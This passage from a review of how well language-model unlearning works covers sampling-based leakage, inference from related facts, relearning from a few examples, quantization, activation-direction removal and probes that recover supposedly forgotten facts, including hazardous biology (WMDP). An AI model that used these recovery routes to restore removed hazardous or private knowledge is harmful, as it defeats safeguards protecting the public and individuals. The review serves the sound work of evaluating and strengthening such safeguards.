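| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| Retrained | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 56.5 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 69.2 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 49.6 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | – | 4.9 | 20.4 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| RULE | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

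Leakage rises steeply with more samples for every method except RULE, the team's own. But gradient difference already leaked nearly as often as the original model under greedy decoding. BLUR-NPO is a better example because it looks successful under greedy decoding but leaks on half the questions when sampled, although the retrained model gives even more correct answers.

The number of samples can also reverse a ranking. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when each question is sampled once, but after 128 samples per question, it has leaked on more questions. Its leaks must be spread over more questions, with a lower chance of a leak each time one is asked. A company that tested with one sample per question would choose LoUK, which would be the worse choice if many users are likely to ask about each person.

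Sampling hardly changes the average. NPO leaked on 19.0 percent of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5 percent of all sampled answers. The questions that had seemed safe, 81 percent of the total, now leaked in 10.7 percent of answers. Those that had leaked under greedy decoding now did so only 62.4 percent of the time, because sampling sometimes produced a wrong answer. The two changes nearly cancel:

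$$0.81\times0.107+0.19\times0.624\approx0.205.$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues criticize the work by Scholten and colleagues for averaging over single answers in this way. The criticism is fair for the averages, but not for the bound on each question's leak rate, because that bound also limits the chance of a leak in any number of attempts.

Top-p mattered more than temperature on TOFU. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, repeating a question more times barely increased leakage, presumably because there were usually only one or two tokens to sample from. One question asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. At a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.2, the worst of 128 answers from NPO's model gave a wrong name, Amos Golan. When top-p was raised to 1, the worst answer gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David. A company could choose safer settings for its own chat service,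 but anyone with a copy of the weights can change them. *STaR* (2026) therefore proposes scoring reasoning models by their worst leak over several decoding strategies.

On the MUSE news articles, the score is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the response. Increasing the number of samples from one to 128 raised the score from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO and from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. Many of the correct answers are a single number, and some matches are probably luck, since even the retrained model gave the right new number for a bus route in at least one of 64 samples.

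On the WMDP biology questions, RMU's leakage also rose with more samples. This is weak evidence for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random would pick the right one of four options at least once in eight attempts 90 percent of the time. The team also had the model write its own answers, and a judge found more leakage there too at high randomness. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26 percent however often the team asked. The NPO model chose a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", 94 percent of the time when it was offered, and its written answers were often gibberish.

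### Why other studies found fewer leaks

Rybak and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 answers for the same 20 TOFU authors and found far less leakage. NPO leaked on 14.75 percent of questions with 100 samples and 18.75 percent with 1,000, while gradient difference leaked on 0.5 and 1.75 percent. SimNPO was the exception, with its leakage rate rising from 2 percent on the plain question to 45.25 percent.

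Their stricter judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their gradient-difference model leaked on none of the plain questions, while the one in the other study had hardly unlearned anything. A method's name is therefore little help in predicting how often a model will leak unless the researchers also report how strongly they applied it.

Repeated sampling can add little in tests of ordinary memorization. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to reproduce strings planted in their training data. Ten samples per string gave broadly the same results as greedy decoding, with a few isolated extra hits. This may be because ten samples are too few. It may also be because these models had not been through unlearning, which makes the previously most likely answer less likely and so can leave a fact ranked just below the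 top, where greedy decoding misses it.

More randomness in a model's answers can also raise leak@k, even if the model knows no more. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, by the same team as *Leak@k*, the model unlearned with RMU leaked on 96.7 percent of TOFU questions in 64 samples per question, compared with 84.3 percent for the original model. The unlearned model almost certainly doesn't contain more information about the TOFU authors than the original. It may produce a wider range of answers, including correct ones to questions that the original keeps getting wrong.

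Scholten and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by making answers about the forget set less varied. They penalized the entropy of the token probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. In their tests, this reduced the risk from sampling. However, less varied answers are safer only if the answer the model settles on is wrong. When Reisizadeh and colleagues combined the penalty with NPO on a different model, that model leaked on 76.4 percent of TOFU questions in 128 samples, slightly more than with NPO alone.

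### One word can release the rest

Sampling one unlikely token can make the rest of an answer the model was meant to forget much more likely. Using the MUSE benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 answers to a question about what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The model was meant to forget the answer, £45.50. After "£", the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of about 18 percent, but the probabilities of the later characters rose to 64 and then 86 percent.

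The unlearning had apparently made the start of the answer unlikely but had little effect on the rest. The same could happen with Marsh. If the model rarely begins a sentence with "She was born in" but almost always continues it with "Tartu", a greedy test will never get as far as "Tartu".

However, the driving-test figures come from only two leaking answers, and part of the increase doesn't depend on having learned the article. Once a model has written "£45.", two digits are almost certain to follow, and many prices end in 50. Giving the same opening to a model retrained without the article would show how much of the confidence comes from having trained on it.

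### Training against the test

RULE, the team's remedy, includes repeated sampling in the training. After an initial round of unlearning, the model answers each forget-set question 20 times. RULE adds every answer that the judge counts as a leak to the forget set, then repeats the unlearning. It also trains the model on correct answers to retain-set questions, so that the model keeps its other knowledge. After three rounds, the TOFU model leaked on 4.1 percent of questions in 128 samples, and its score on the retain set was slightly higher than the original model's.

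The training and the test used the same 400 questions and the same judge. The low score is therefore good evidence that the model rarely answers these questions in a way this judge would recognize. It is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because training against a test can make the test worse at exposing facts the model retains.

The MUSE experiment is fairer because GPT-4o wrote the training questions from the forgotten articles, and the team checked that none overlapped with the test. Applying RULE to the BLUR-NPO model lowered its score at 128 samples from 0.79 to 0.68. At one sample the score rose from 0.12 to 0.15, and performance on the retained articles fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The improvement at 128 samples is much smaller than on TOFU, but the two experiments also differ in model, data and scoring, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the new questions.

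On TOFU, RULE also scores far below the retrained model, which gives a correct answer to 62.2 percent of the questions within 128 samples. Avoiding the correct answer this often can reveal it, as can a multiple-choice score below chance.

*Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) gives an example of why such overcorrection matters. Someone might want a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis to test how it would have made decisions before the crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20 percent, a model that had unlearned too much would put it lower, and the test would be misleading.

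Their own method tries to match the retrained model. It trains two small models, one with the forget set and one without, and uses the difference between their token scores to correct the large model's scores. It then trains the large model to produce the corrected probabilities by itself. On TOFU, the resulting model matched the retrained model on leak@k, although the training did not optimize for that measure.

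## Experiments that approach a fact through related facts

Suppose a model has learned three facts about a family: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and Camila's child is Wyatt. A company makes the model forget the third fact. When someone asks who Camila's child is, in any wording or language, the model answers "I don't know". But it still names Xavier as Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, so anyone who asks about both can work out the third fact.

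The example comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They call unlearning superficial if the model loses a fact but keeps other facts that imply it.

### Deep unlearning

Let $\mathcal K$ be the set of facts a model knows and $\mathcal R$ a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child". The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal K,\mathcal R)$ contains the facts in $\mathcal K$ and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as often as necessary. If unlearning removes the facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ only if

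$$k\notin\Omega(\mathcal K\setminus U,\ \mathcal R).$$

In the example, the company would have to remove the target and either of the facts about Xavier. Larger families have more routes to the target. If Wyatt has a sister and the model knows that Camila is her mother, the company must block that route too. A set of facts is minimal if removing all of them blocks every route, but keeping any one of them would leave a route open. One target can have several minimal sets, and some contain more than ten facts.

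Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical details and 48 rules about families. They taught these facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. Then they used four unlearning methods to make each model forget 55 family relationships, one at a time. Recall is the highest share of any minimal set that the model lost. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that it kept.

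No method reached 80 percent on both recall and accuracy for any model. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little damage to other facts. But at a recall of at least 80 percent, the best average accuracy was 77 percent, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. At that accuracy, the model loses about 160 other facts to forget one. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs.

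Even 80 percent recall is too lenient a standard, because the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts unless the model has lost every fact in at least one minimal set. However, the researchers could find only some of the minimal sets for each target, so the true recall may sometimes be higher than they report.

A program, rather than the model, makes the deductions by applying the rules to the facts the model still gives, so the result describes what a patient questioner could work out. The program also treats every rule as certain, although in a real family Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

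### When related facts are only evidence

Outside invented families, related facts often make a conclusion likely without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* accounts for this and for the model's uncertainty. The researchers used a database built largely from Wikipedia to choose 200 facts that each of two models knew, then applied five unlearning methods.

After unlearning, the researchers started from the subject of a forgotten fact and took nearby names from the database. They asked the model whether each name had a given relation to the subject and gave it the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". If the model chose "yes" with enough confidence, they recorded the relation and continued from the new name, for up to three steps. This produced a graph of the facts around the target, with a confidence level for each.

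The researchers then told a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly the graph supported the target, using only the facts in the graph. They read its reasoning in 50 cases and found that it had used only those facts every time. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. Some disagreements arose because the students had overlooked a route in a graph of 50 to 100 facts.

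The unlearning score is the relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 gives 0.6. The researchers also calculated the score from the target fact alone, which is closer to what an ordinary test measures. Including the related facts lowered the score by at least 20 percent in 33 of 40 combinations of model, method and training setup.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because many of the methods had hardly worked in the first place. One score fell by 74 percent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. The median fall was about 0.08 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A better example is one version of NPO on Llama 3 8B, which scored 0.69 on the target alone and 0.59 with the related facts. This version left 94 percent of the model's answers about neighboring facts unchanged, so the model was largely intact.

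One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. The model's outputs became uncertain about this fact, but they still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could still infer the targeted fact from these two. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a firm can be known for its work for a company without having designed every building the company owns.

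The yes-or-no questions also give the model the names it is supposed to connect. Someone who asks whether Marsh's brother was born in Tartu must already have thought of Tartu. The method is therefore better at showing what the model can confirm than what someone with no answer in mind could learn from the model.

### Questions that need the forgotten fact

A tester can ask a question that requires the unlearned fact as a step, instead of trying to rebuild the fact itself. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), an early study, used questions such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" A model that has unlearned who runs Tesla should no longer be able to work out the answer.

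Combining NPO with further training on the retain set lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the forgotten facts from 99.2 to 66.8 percent. Its accuracy on questions that build on those facts fell only from 98.1 to 90.0 percent. However, a correct answer to one of these questions doesn't prove that the model used the forgotten fact. For example, it may have learned the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive from a page that states it in those words.

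In a smaller model, Phi-3.5 mini, the same method lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts from 89.1 to 36.6 percent but raised accuracy on the longer questions from 81.4 to 88.5 percent. Accuracy on longer questions that involved no forgotten fact rose by a similar amount, so the extra training probably made the model better at longer questions in general.

Reversing a question can also reveal that unlearning was narrow. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, trained Llama 3 8B to forget facts using only direct questions, then tested other forms of question. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions, 0.41 on questions that chained two or three facts, and 0.21 on reversed questions. Before unlearning, all three scores were about 0.1. A company that asks only "Where was Marsh born?" could miss that the model still answers "Which botanist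 was born in Tartu?"

### Six forms of reasoning

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six forms of reasoning on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights and six unlearning methods. Their "forget quality" is unrelated to TOFU's p-value. It is the relative fall in accuracy:

$$\text{forget quality}=100\times\left(1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}\right).$$

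The table gives results for two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words from the forget set.

| What the question requires | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a single fact | 59.0 | 5.8 |
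| Chaining facts forward | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Reasoning back from a negated consequence | 27.6 | −43.9 |
| Ruling out an alternative | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Using another name for the same thing | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Finding what two things share | 69.4 | 72.5 |

The task-vector method appears slightly more effective on forward chains than on single facts, but less than half as effective when the model has to reason back from a negated consequence. If the original model answered 60 of 100 questions of each form correctly, the unlearned model would answer about 22 of the forward chains and 43 of the backward ones. A test with only forward chains would make the method look much more effective than the full set does. No single form is always the hardest to suppress. For example, the task-vector method gets some of its weakest results on questions that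 require ruling out an alternative, while attention shifting gets some of its strongest.

### What the negative scores mean

A negative score means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before. At −54.8, its accuracy rose to about 1.55 times the original, for example from 50 percent to 77. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, the original model answered at most 65 percent of these questions correctly.

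Attention shifting probably changed how the model handled questions of this form, so that the model made better use of facts it already had, since the method was not supposed to teach it any of the answers. The score therefore combines the loss of facts with changes in the ability to answer. A model that forgot some facts but improved equally on questions about others would score zero. Likewise, the loss of facts may be larger than a score of 27.6 suggests, or part of that score may come from a loss of reasoning ability unrelated to forgetting.

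Some questions may be answerable without the forgotten fact. In one sample question, based on the Harry Potter books, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that "Entity X" won't. Someone who had never heard of Harry Potter could conclude from these premises that Entity X is not a student of Dumbledore. If many questions about negated consequences are like this, a low score for that form partly reflects questions that didn't depend on anything the model was meant to forget.

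Qian and colleagues had people check whether each question in a sample could be broken down into the intended single facts, and the data set scored above 98 out of 100. This check doesn't establish that a model needs those facts to answer the question.

### Cutting the supporting facts

If someone can infer the target fact from related facts, a company could remove some of them too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this with facts from Harry Potter in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. To make a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, the company must also deal with the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's.

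Their method asks the model for facts connected to the target and searches its internal states for names missing from its answers. Another model checks which chains of facts support the target. The method then looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts to remove that has the lowest total weight and includes at least one fact from every chain. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it, on the assumption that confident knowledge is more useful.

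The researchers made two models forget 100 targets each. The table gives the results for NPO on Gemma 4 31B. The first score measures how much unlearning weakened or broke the chains of supporting facts. The second is the share of answers about neighboring facts that stayed the same, and the third is accuracy on a reasoning test.

| What the model had to forget | Number of facts | Chains weakened or broken | Neighboring answers unchanged | Reasoning |
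|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Targets only | 100 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Removing every supporting fact gives a perfect first score, but the model can no longer solve any of the reasoning problems. The minimum cut avoids most of this damage and leaves more of the chains intact. On the other model, Qwen3.5 27B, the minimum cut raised NPO's score for broken chains from 0.79 to 0.93, but the share of neighboring answers that stayed the same fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

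Part of that improvement came from using a larger forget set. When the researchers enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, the same size as the minimum-cut set, NPO's score rose to 0.89. Choosing the supporting facts raised it only to 0.93 and accounted for most of the loss in neighboring answers.

Someone may still be able to deduce the target when the score is high. The score is an average over chains, about 32 per target in the tests on Qwen. If two of the 32 stayed intact and the rest broke, the score would be 0.94, but either of the two would be enough to deduce the target. The cut also covers only the chains that the search found.

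Even when unlearning works perfectly, it removes facts that nobody asked the company to remove, because the target fact could be deduced from them. For example, removing the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings may also require removing who Ginny's father is.

Choi and colleagues proposed an alternative that leaves the supporting facts unchanged. Their system splits a question into smaller ones, gets provisional answers from the original model, and refuses to answer if the unlearned model is too uncertain about any of them. But the company must keep running the original model, which still contains the fact that was meant to be forgotten.

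### Does a deducible fact count as retained?

Suppose Marsh has a twin brother, Karl, and a page about him says he was born in Tartu. The company retrains its model from scratch without any page that gives Marsh's own birthplace. When asked where she was born, the model answers "Tartu", which it infers from Karl's birthplace because twins are nearly always born in the same town.

Unlearning has succeeded by the formal definition, because the company has produced the retrained model itself. The page about Karl was never in the forget set. By this standard, a fact that a model can deduce does not count as retained if the retrained model would deduce it too.

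Deep unlearning is a different goal from equivalence to a model retrained without the target fact. If Wu and colleagues had retrained a model on all their facts except the one about Camila's child, it would still have learned the two facts about Xavier and would have failed their test. To pass, a model must lose facts that the retrained model keeps, which makes it less like the retrained model. Failing a deep unlearning test is therefore evidence against equivalence only if the retrained model would have passed.

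A retrained model may even deduce a fact without writing out the steps. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can infer information from hints scattered across their training documents. In one task, a model correctly identified an unnamed city as Paris from indirect evidence alone, with no examples or written reasoning in the prompt. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Models have improved a lot since then, so a current one would probably find more of these connections.

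If Marsh wanted to keep her birthplace private, she may not care whether the model remembered it or deduced it, because the answer exposes her either way. Under a privacy standard, a fact therefore counts as retained if the model can deduce it.

The difference matters more if someone can identify a person from leftover details. Suppose the company searches for Marsh's name and removes every page that mentions it together with her health. The search would miss a forum post in which an unnamed botanist, the winner of a certain medal in 1998, describes her treatment for depression. Another page lists the medal's winners. A user could ask the model who won in 1998 and what it knows about that winner's health, and connect the two answers. The retrained model would have learned from both pages, so equivalence permits this result.

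Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this kind of inference by giving models the text of real Reddit profiles. The models inferred attributes such as location, income and sex, and their first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. They could still infer attributes after the text was anonymized. Because the text was in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show that models would combine such details from their training data, but it suggests that removing names gives little protection.

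However, the privacy standard has no obvious limit. If every fact that someone could infer counts as retained, the company might have to delete the list of medal winners, Karl's birthplace and much else that is harmless or public. Deleting the list would protect Marsh very little if anyone can find it on the web. Deleting the forum post would help more, because it contains the sensitive information and few people would otherwise come across it. A useful privacy test would therefore measure how much easier the model makes it to learn something about Marsh for a user with a specified set of outside sources.

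### Knowledge that the prompt supplies

A user can also give the model the missing knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses this to argue that unlearning alone cannot stop a capable model from performing forbidden tasks. Suppose a company removes the concept of a tiger so that its model can't reason about tigers, but keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for other animals, such as zebras. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

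Retraining from scratch wouldn't help, because a model never trained on text about tigers could use the same definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a company must also filter prompts and answers for attempts to reintroduce the knowledge. They concede that filters have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

The paper offers an argument but no experiment, and the strength of the argument depends on how much information the user has to supply. A user can describe a tiger in one sentence, but a dangerous laboratory procedure might require pages of specialist instructions. Someone who already has those instructions gains less from the model, and removing such knowledge from it could still stop people who don't have them.

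Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument, which applies less well to a fact like Marsh's birthplace because a user who states the birthplace in a prompt already knows it. But a model can also infer something private from harmless details in a prompt. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a company retrains a model without a person's data but keeps data about similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about the person's health. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had already warned that a model can violate someone's privacy by guessing correctly from data about others. Deleting every page about Marsh would not prevent a model from making such a guess about her.

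## Experiments that retrain or look inside a model that passed output tests

Suppose Marsh's model never names Tartu, however people word the question or how often they ask it. An engineer with the model's weights can test it further. In a relearning test, the engineer trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether it regains the information faster than a model that never had it could learn it. The engineer can also train a small model, called a probe, to read the information from the unlearned model's internal states.

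### Same outputs, different weights

If matching outputs proved that knowledge was gone, two models with the same outputs should need the same amount of training to regain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, with Korean as the forget set. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design, the retrained model, on only the English.

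They then used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that the retrained model gives to token $i$ and $Q(i)$ is the student's. The divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability.

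Two student models learned from the retrained model's outputs on English and Korean text. One started from the weights of the model that knew Korean, and the other from random weights. The divergence between each student's outputs and the retrained model's fell almost to zero, so on ordinary text both students behaved like a model that had never learned Korean.

Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the Korean in the original training data. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each update, and recorded the best result at each point, as someone trying to recover the knowledge would. The student that started from the old weights relearned Korean much faster than the one that started from random weights, which was about as slow as the retrained model. They found the same pattern in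 models with 300 million weights that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A tester who saw only the students' answers to ordinary prompts would have had no reason to trust one over the other. But the match is an average over ordinary text, so a rare prompt might still have distinguished them. Korean is also a broad skill rather than a single fact like a birthplace, and some of the head start may have come from training on any second language. Putting an old model trained on English and Finnish through the same steps would have shown how much of it came from Korean.

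### Teaching some facts and testing others

A relearning test for single facts can fail by teaching the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by training the model on some of the facts it was meant to unlearn and testing it on others.

They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and unlearning had removed the year completely, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method,

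$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Nobody can measure this quantity directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from what they can recover. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of 785 facts, retrained it on 628 facts from each set and tested it on the other 157. They chose nearly independent facts, so knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, does not help anyone guess that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions with four options.

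They express the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The original model gets the same retraining, so practice at multiple-choice questions should help both models. But the rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent and the unlearned one 70.4, the rate would be 88 percent, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 83 percent of the original's lead over random guessing.

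Retraining brought back most of the dates of historical events even when the researchers had applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that accuracy on material the model should keep fell to 25 percent.

Deeb and Roger tested the method's reliability in two further experiments. In the first, they invented random names and birth years and gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the retraining taught it little about them. In the second, they built a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent, about the same as for birthdays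 the model was supposed to keep. Output tests seldom come with such a check of how often they detect retained facts, although this one covered only one model and one way of hiding facts.

When the researchers first taught the random birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent. A model that never learned the birthdays would achieve about the same rate, assuming the original model answered nearly every question correctly. Only RMU left most of the birthdays recoverable. The facts had come back in an earlier version of the experiment, but a few names had mistakenly appeared twice with different birthdays, and correcting that mistake reversed the result.

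Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach their facts by fine-tuning, may make an unlearning method look more effective than it would be on a biography from the original training data. A low recovery rate is also weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they remain. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network could still produce a low rate, because retraining the model on 628 facts would not bring back the other 157.

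### Ten examples on another subject

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) taught their models even less. They tested versions of Zephyr-7B trained to unlearn hazardous biology on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. For comparison, they trained another version to prefer refusals. The table gives accuracy in percent. The original model scored 64.4.

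| Treatment after unlearning | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Training on ten texts about permitted biology restored over 90 percent of the performance that RMU had removed. Those texts cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions about a different subject. All three models recovered fully after training on 1,000 retain-set examples. Doshi and Stickland likewise found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of a model's earlier performance.

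The last row of the table involves no training. Łucki and colleagues compared the internal states of the original and unlearned models, found the direction of the average difference at each layer, and removed it from the unlearned model's states while it was answering. The correction is the same for every question, so it cannot supply individual answers. For RMU, it restored the original accuracy, which means the weights still held the knowledge and a fairly simple disturbance was blocking it.

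Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on loosely related public text. For hazardous biology, they used general background paragraphs and checked that none directly answered a test question. GPT-4 graded Zephyr's written answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 for the original model, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 5.2 after training on the background text. The grades reflect fluency as well as knowledge, and the unlearned model wrote gibberish in the published example, so part of the rise may come from learning to write sentences again. The result for RMU also depended on the form of the test, since the model relearned multiple-choice answers easily but the researchers could not get it to complete sentences.

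Their experiment with lists of first names is cleaner. The pair "Anthony Mark" appeared in lists that Llama 2 7B had memorized, and unlearning stopped the model from producing it. The researchers then trained the model on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so this training never included "Mark". When the original data contained the pair seven times, the model completed it in every test after 17 steps. With three occurrences, it did so in 23 percent of tests, and with one, it never did. A birthplace that appears in a single biography may therefore be harder to bring back than a famous fact.

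### Why unrelated text can restore a fact

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the new training text matters more than its subject. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of TOFU's authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names. They trained some models further on other questions about the same ten authors, which contained the names, and others on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more often. For example, learning that an author born in Taipei is called Hsiao Yun-Hwa can help a model recover the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, even though neither name can be inferred from the other.

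Yoon and colleagues explain this by measuring which words unlearning had suppressed. It had mainly suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and the names less so. Training on other authors taught the model to write the phrase again, and it then produced the name as well. Similarly, when sampling produced a "£", the rest of a forgotten price became likely.

They also repeated earlier tests that seemed to show that training on related text restores answers best. Those tests had trained the models for longer on the related text. With equal training, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did.

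### Storing the weights less precisely

Rounding a model's weights, which Dorna and colleagues used to test metrics, can also restore information without teaching the model anything. Operators often store weights in fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the computer rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so rounding cancels the change. Eight bits allow 256 values over the same range, about 0.006 apart, so the two weights stay distinct. If unlearning makes many changes this small, perhaps to protect the model's other abilities, four-bit storage can undo much of its effect.

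*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten knowledge when stored at four bits, but at eight bits behaved much as they did at full precision. Full recovery is unlikely because rounding also damages knowledge. On MUSE's news articles, four-bit storage lowered the original model's knowledge score from 63.9 to 54.4.

If a fact returns after the model's weights are rounded, some trace of it must have remained in them. If it does not return, that doesn't show the unlearning method removed it, because a method could also pass by changing every weight enough for the changes to survive rounding.

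### Reading the layers one by one

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the source of the theorem separating what outputs reveal from what hidden states contain, also looks for hidden facts in real unlearned models. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a separate probe for each layer on 80 percent of the forget set. Each probe is a scoring matrix like the one that normally follows only the last layer. At each position in a correct answer, it receives only its layer's hidden state and learns to make the correct next token more probable. The researchers then tested the probe by having it generate free-form answers to the other 20 percent of the questions.

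On MUSE, several unlearned models reproduced almost no news text word for word, but probes recovered a good deal of it at several layers. On questions about the articles, probes on the last few layers scored higher than the models' own answers. Nearly every method tested on TOFU also left more of the information in the model's hidden states than appeared in its outputs.

One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on layer 28, three layers before the last, gave 2005 for all three. The theorem describes a fact that survives in the last hidden state but that the scoring matrix cannot express. In this example the fact was readable at layer 28, so the layers after it may also help suppress it.

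Different probes recovered different amounts of information from RMU's layers. On WMDP biology, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, and so the best unlearning result, at 31.2 percent against 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. In an earlier study, simple probes trained to pick the right option from RMU's hidden states recovered little. But the new probes, which generate full answers, recovered more from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO.

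### Does the probe read the fact or learn it?

A probe trained on forgotten answers could learn some of them itself rather than find them in the model. For Llama 2 7B, a scoring matrix has about 131 million weights, more than enough to memorize a few hundred answers. Testing on separate questions prevents the probe from scoring well by repeating memorized answers, but only if the training questions do not reveal the test answers.

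TOFU does not guarantee that its facts are independent of each other. A random split would put about 16 of an author's 20 questions in the probe's training data. Those 16 might mention the author's country and several books, and the probe could guess the genre from them. Deeb and Roger chose independent facts to prevent such guessing. The MUSE example is more convincing because answers about other news stories would hardly reveal the year of a stag party, but the researchers chose which example to show. The paper also reports no results for the same probes on a model that never learned the material.

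Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens, which requires no training. They applied the model's own scoring matrix to earlier layers and took the most probable of the four options. At the best layer, accuracy was 48.2 percent for refusal training and 38.6 percent for NPO, about 20 and 9 points higher than for the models' normal answers. Picking the best of many layers inflates these figures a little, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Some of the knowledge was therefore already in the hidden states, not learned by a probe.

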